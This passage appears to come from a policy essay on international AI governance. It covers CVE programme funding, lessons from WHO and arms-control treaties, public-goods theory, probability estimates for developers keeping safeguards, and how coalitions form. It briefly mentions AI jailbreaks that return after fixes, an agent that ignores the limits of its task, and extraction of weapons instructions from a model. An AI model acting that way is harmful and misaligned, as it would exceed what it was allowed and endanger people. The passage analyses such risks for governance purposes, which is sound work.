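The United States still funds CVE. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated their contract, and that CVE appears to have moved from competing for leftover money to having a protected line in CISA's budget. The CVE Board's minutes (2026) record an assurance in January that there would be no funding cliff when the 11-month extension ended in March.

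The contract's terms are secret. At the same meeting, a board member again asked to see it, and MITRE's staff again refused. ENISA told CSO Online that it could not see the funding arrangements either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the money will last or what CISA can demand in return. Europeans have reportedly begun to discuss changing an EU law on product security so that it refers to ENISA numbers instead of CVE numbers.

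CISA wants to keep leading the CVE programme. In September 2025 it argued that private companies should not run the list because they have a reason to play down flaws in their own products. That is a fair objection to control by software companies, and it applies equally to AI developers that decide among themselves which weaknesses to disclose. It is a weaker objection to the CVE Foundation's proposal for a charity with many backers, including CISA. Several board members told The Record anonymously that the American government should support the programme without directing it.

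Congress may settle part of the argument. In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported a plan to write CISA's role in the programme into the annual defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). A law would make it harder for an administration to drop the programme quietly, but it would also tie the list more closely to one country, and Congress could still refuse to fund the programme. Officials have warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

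The programme needs that flexibility because AI models have become good at finding flaws. By 18 September, the programme had published more than 67,000 records in 2026, and one forecast put the year's total at about 96,000, roughly double the figure for 2025. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) names Anthropic's Mythos as one of the models speeding up discovery. CISA responded in September with a plan to improve the quality of records, but IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) quotes a consultant pointing out that it sets no deadlines.

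### Was the channel outside multilateral bodies safer?

The CVE programme has no General Assembly where governments can vote against it and no membership that a president can renounce. The United States still came within a day of stopping it, despite supporting it throughout. When the United States left WHO, by contrast, other governments paid more, laboratories kept exchanging samples and experts met on schedule.

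WHO was less vulnerable to losing a sponsor because many countries funded it. The CVE programme had many contributors but only one sponsor, and the other governments that relied on it had no established way to take over its funding. A single sponsor can also restore funding as well as withdraw it quickly. CISA ended the CVE crisis in an evening, while WHO has needed more than a year of cuts and negotiations to adjust.

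Some AI arrangements have a similar weakness. The International AI Safety Report depends heavily on British support, and the Frontier Model Forum's six members are all American companies, subject to the same government. A second funder in another country would protect such bodies better than a change in their legal form.

The CVE programme is a less useful guide to AI incident warnings. A software flaw usually belongs to an identifiable product and version, and the supplier can often fix it. An AI jailbreak may work on several developers' models and return in a slightly different form after each fix. Governments also have no settled format for reporting AI incidents, and the CVE record format suits a security flaw in a web portal much better than an agent that ignores the limits of its task. The programme lists only flaws that are already public, whereas developers would have to keep secret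 a method of extracting weapons instructions from a model.

Neither precedent involves restraint. A country that shares a flu virus can still make any vaccine it likes, and a company that publishes a flaw can still release its next product. Countries give up much more when they promise to limit a strategic technology, so arms control is the closer comparison. When the United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, the treaty collapsed and both countries were free to build the weapons it had banned.

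## Which tasks need many countries and which need only a few

The influenza network kept working after the United States left WHO. If one laboratory stops analysing viruses, others can take over some of its work. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed when one of its two parties left, because no other country could keep the American promise not to build them.

The economist Scott Barrett explains this difference in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He studies public goods, such as clean air, which one country can enjoy without leaving less for others and from which nobody can exclude a country. Every country is therefore tempted to let others pay. How much damage this does depends on how countries' efforts combine:

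- **Best effort:** the result depends on the country that does most. An American charity funded the research behind two polio vaccines, and people all over the world now use them.
- **Sum of efforts:** every contribution counts, wherever it comes from. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way.
- **Weakest effort:** the result depends on the country that does least. A disease survives if a single country fails to eliminate it.

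Goods that depend on the country that does the least can easily fail, even when their benefits far exceed their cost. Smallpox eradication nearly failed, although it cost about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world an estimated $1.35 billion a year.

### Matching the tasks to the types

| Task | How efforts combine | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Mostly best effort | One capable producer that others trust |
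| Common test methods and standards | Best effort to write them, coordination to adopt them | A few good drafters, then everyone whose results others want to compare |
| Incident warnings | Sum of efforts | For each incident, whoever knows about it and whoever is at risk |
| Commitments of restraint | Weakest effort, if one developer can cause the harm alone | Every developer able to cause it |

**Shared evidence** needs few countries because one good report can serve everyone. Barrett argues that the country with the most to gain will probably pay alone, if it has to, when its benefit would exceed the whole cost. Britain's support for the International AI Safety Report looks like an example. If no single country would gain enough but several together would, they have to share the cost, as European governments do for the physics laboratory CERN. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*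 (2023) proposes a joint AI safety project on this scale, with its own engineers and computing power, and expects a few concerned governments and laboratories to lead it.

Wider participation still broadens testing, for example to languages that developers rarely test. But a developer's confidential test results are not a public good, because the developer can withhold them from others.

**Common methods** mostly require coordination, which Barrett treats separately from the three types of effort. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to match its neighbours, without being forced to. A testing agency likewise gains by using the method that others use. But early drafters have a lot of influence, because a poor standard can persist once everyone has learned it. As with standards for AI agents, the incentive to conform is weaker when a strict test could delay a profitable product.

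Each country that shares **incident warnings** makes the others safer, even if some countries stay silent. But if the party that knows about a particular incident doesn't report it, nobody else can. When SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. China belonged to WHO, but the rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Universal membership did not help because the reporting duty was too narrow. The AI incident laws were also too narrow when OpenAI found the Medicare breach.

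**Restraint** depends on the least careful developer when one developer alone can cause a disaster. If a single model without safeguards helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, safeguards on every other model cannot undo the harm. Other harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, accumulate, so each developer that prevents some of them helps.

Preventing even the worst harms does not require restraint from every country. In a review of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate. Similarly, a country without a frontier AI developer has little to restrain, at least until it can obtain a dangerous model from elsewhere.

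Restraint may need many participants to be effective, but it is also harder to enforce among many countries than between two. If two countries promise to limit themselves and one cheats, the other can credibly threaten to drop its own promise, because neither wants to be the only one holding back. In a large group, abandoning the agreement to punish one cheat would hurt all the loyal members, so they may carry on without the cheat. Other countries, for example, implemented the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States refused to ratify it. Companies have the same difficulty with enforcement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that they cannot credibly promise to keep up safety standards unless someone outside enforces them.

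Anomaly also criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover aims that people do not share. This objection applies to a general slowdown in AI. The Trump administration would see lost growth and a smaller lead over China as harms, so it may not want a slowdown at all. The theory works better for narrower promises, such as keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons, where every government can see that it would benefit.

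### Ten states, 45 links

Ten states that want to exchange incident warnings through bilateral channels need 45 channels, one for each pair. In general, *n* states need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, so all 193 UN members would need 18,528. With a single forum, the ten states need only ten memberships, and an eleventh state would join once instead of negotiating ten more bilateral channels.

The calculation assumes that every pair needs a channel, that all channels cost about the same and that the forum would do the same job. None of these is quite true for AI:

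- If nearly all warnings came from American developers, each of the other nine states would need a channel only to Washington, for a total of nine. If China were also a major source, each of the other eight states would need two channels, and the two powers would need one between them, making 17.
- A common message format would make each new channel much cheaper, even without a forum.
- States may say less in a forum because every member hears it. Ten states that tell each other very little could be worse off than three pairs that speak freely.

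Nine channels to Washington would also depend on one government. If it stopped answering, every other state would lose its warnings at once. A full set of 45 channels would lose only nine, though those might be the most important.

### Two developers or twenty

Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 0.95 probability of keeping an important safeguard for a year. If they decide independently, the probability that two developers both keep it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The probability that all 20 developers in a larger group keep it is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36. Each of the 20 would need a probability of about 0.995 to bring the group's probability back to 0.90.

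| Assumption | Probability that everyone keeps the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Two developers, one year | 0.90 |
| Two developers, five years | 0.60 |
| Twenty developers, one year | 0.36 |
| Twenty developers that always act alike, one year | 0.95 |
| Nineteen developers at 0.99 and one at 0.50, one year | 0.41 |

In practice, developers do not decide independently. A shared law or safety tool makes them more likely to act alike, so there is a higher chance that they all keep the safeguard. But if the law is repealed or the tool has a flaw, they may all fail together. If one developer drops the safeguard and the others follow to stay competitive, the chance of a perfect year is still 0.36, but a bad year becomes much worse.

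Developers also differ in how careful they are. In the last row of the table, raising the weakest developer from 0.50 to 0.95 would raise the overall probability from 0.41 to about 0.78, while making the other 19 perfect would raise it only to 0.50. An agreement among careful companies therefore does little to reduce this kind of risk if the careless one doesn't join.

The calculation also assumes that one failure is enough for disaster. If harms add up instead, 20 developers at 0.95 would produce one failure a year on average, and the other 19 would still prevent most of the harm. How alarming 0.36 is therefore depends on which kind of danger is involved. Risk also builds up over time in a small group, and even two developers have only a 0.60 chance of avoiding a failure for five years.

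### One central body or many overlapping ones

Natorski cites a survey that found 47 proposals for global AI institutions. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade and environmental agreements to compare a central body with a patchwork of institutions, and does not firmly favour either. A well-designed central body could be valuable, but a bad one that nobody could replace might be worse than a patchwork.

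The political scientists Keohane and Victor (2010) view the patchwork more favourably in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. They define a "regime complex" as a loosely linked set of institutions with no overall hierarchy. They argue that a single comprehensive institution emerges only when nearly all the most powerful countries want much the same thing. The United States and China disagree even on whether the UN should govern AI, so the realistic alternative to a patchwork is a weak central body. In lecture slides on the same subject, Keohane (2010) recommended a regime complex as a way to "make the best of a bad situation", conceding that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better.

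The main appeal of a central body is its power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. But the WTO had American support, and Cihon and colleagues suggest that such bodies may simply reflect the power of the states that back them. A central body for AI could not count on American support.

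**Speed** favours small groups. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months, although it also covered many more subjects. A standing body can be quicker because its members do not have to negotiate its powers each time. The UN's AI panel, for instance, could issue a brief on the Hugging Face attack without a new vote. Speed is therefore a much stronger argument against founding a central AI agency than against using existing bodies.

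**Forum shopping** means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired answer. Rich countries moved intellectual property protection from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Washington makes a similar choice on AI when it votes against the UN panel but works with the Network. Weaker parties can also benefit from changing forums. Campaigners took the landmine issue out of stalled UN talks and won a treaty banning the weapons, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Changing forums can produce a stronger text, but it doesn't bring in the powers that held out in the original forum.

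Duplication wastes money and scarce experts' time, and it is hardest on governments that cannot send someone to every meeting. It can also produce contradictory rules. For nearly three decades, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of replacement chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Some duplication is still worth funding. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report overlap, but either could continue if the other lost its funding. Two incompatible formats for incident warnings would not provide that kind of backup.

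**Brittleness** is the danger that a central body fails all at once or can't adapt. A patchwork of institutions fails completely only if all its parts fail together, but those parts often depend on the same governments. Kraus found that NATO, the Munich Security Conference, the G7 and the Paris summit all gave AI risks less attention in 2025. A pledge by AI companies to protect elections, signed in Munich in 2024, expired that December, and the next conference made no effort to replace it. Having several institutions therefore gives little protection if the governments that lead them change their minds.

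Keohane and Victor would judge a patchwork of institutions by standards that include coherence, effectiveness and accountability, and they found that the climate arrangements of the time did not meet them. The existence of many AI institutions is no better evidence that they work.

### Who gets a say

The most serious objection to small groups is that they write rules for countries that had no part in writing them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that no country can escape the risks of AI or control them alone, and concludes that the UN should be at the centre of a global framework. Most of its contributors come from Chinese institutions, and it criticises export controls, so the conclusion suits Beijing. The objection is still a good one, because accidents like the Medicare breach can harm countries that had no say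 in the rules.

Excluded countries also have little bargaining power. Chatham House observes that many developing countries depend on the United States or China for the technology and prioritize access to it over writing their own rules. So their silence about a rule made in Washington or Beijing is weak evidence that they agree with it. A government that had no say in a rule also has less reason to enforce it at home.

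Defenders of small groups can reply that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. If the two governments make their own companies test models and keep safeguards, they reduce the danger to everyone without telling other governments what to do. Waiting for the other 191 governments to approve would leave people in those countries less safe.

This argument is persuasive for limits that the two countries place on themselves, but it does not justify their deciding who else may buy advanced chips, use a leading model or train one. Such a rule would protect their lead as well as public safety, and the countries it restricted would have had no vote. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, since it recognises only five nuclear powers, but the states that gave up the weapons at least chose to join.

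Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the reply further. Two governments can control the decision to release such a model if its developer is in one of their countries. After release, safety depends on everyone who runs a copy, because users can remove many of the safeguards. If 1,000 organisations run the model and each has a 0.999 probability of keeping the safeguards, the chance that all of them do is about 0.37. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore work well for closed models but lose much of its effect within months if open models catch up that quickly. Protection would then depend more on measures in many countries, such as stronger cyber defences and checks by companies that make DNA to order.

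The United States and China could respond by agreeing to stop the release of dangerous open models. That might be justified for a model that gives real help with biological weapons, but the objection that two countries lack the legitimacy to decide for others is also strongest here. Open models let researchers in poorer countries test and adapt AI without permission from an American or Chinese company. A ban would take away some of that independence without giving them a say. If the two powers want other countries to accept a ban, they should at least publish the evidence for it and let others challenge the threshold.

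### How small agreements grow, or harden into blocs

An agreement that starts small can grow. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, which gave them a reason to join. Amendments in 1990 added payments to developing countries for the extra cost of complying. Almost every country eventually joined, and members are eliminating nearly 100 chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

An AI agreement would be harder to build than the Montreal Protocol was. Anomaly notes that industry had fairly cheap substitutes for the chemicals the Protocol first targeted, whereas a company that gives up a more capable AI model has no cheap substitute for it. The founders of an AI agreement could still offer newcomers computing power, training for testers or access to test tools. They should be careful about withholding incident warnings as a punishment, because an unprotected hospital in a country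 outside the agreement endangers its patients and possibly other networks.

Trade agreements attracted new members even without a threat, because early members gained access to each other's markets and extended the same terms to newcomers. Many separate agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades. Test methods could spread in a similar way, and faster, if each new user makes the results more useful to the others.

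The founders also have to keep their promises. In the 2000s the United States set up a six-country partnership on climate technology. It soon found the group too small and started another with 16 countries, later 17. Keohane and Victor say the original partnership never reached its potential, partly because some officials in the Bush administration opposed any effort against global warming, so the benefits on offer were not widely seen as credible. An AI agreement led by Washington could have the same trouble if partners expect the next president to abandon it.

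When countries agree to limit AI development, the order of joining matters more, because the first countries to limit their developers face the same prisoner's dilemma as a laboratory that slows down alone. The founders could avoid this by making the limits take effect only once every country with a leading developer has joined. The United States and China could then each sign without fear of being the only one to slow down. However, either could also block the agreement by staying out.

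Small agreements tend to become blocs when members gain from keeping others out. A shared warning system becomes more useful as more countries report to it, but a coalition formed to secure scarce chips gives each member less if it admits everyone. Pax Silica is partly a coalition of this second kind. Chatham House notes that scholars such as Anton Leicht think coalitions based on economic interests could be stronger than those based on shared values. Shared economic interests may bind the members more closely, but they would not make the coalition easier for China to join.

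Technical choices can have the same effect. Europe and North America long used different television standards, partly because a separate standard gave manufacturers a smaller market with less competition. If the American coalition and China's AI partners each adopted their own tests and incident formats, companies and agencies would build tools around them. Merging the two systems later would require at least one side to replace its tools and accept its rival's rules. Publishing the formats early and letting outsiders propose changes would make this split less likely, even while the two sides kept competing over chips.
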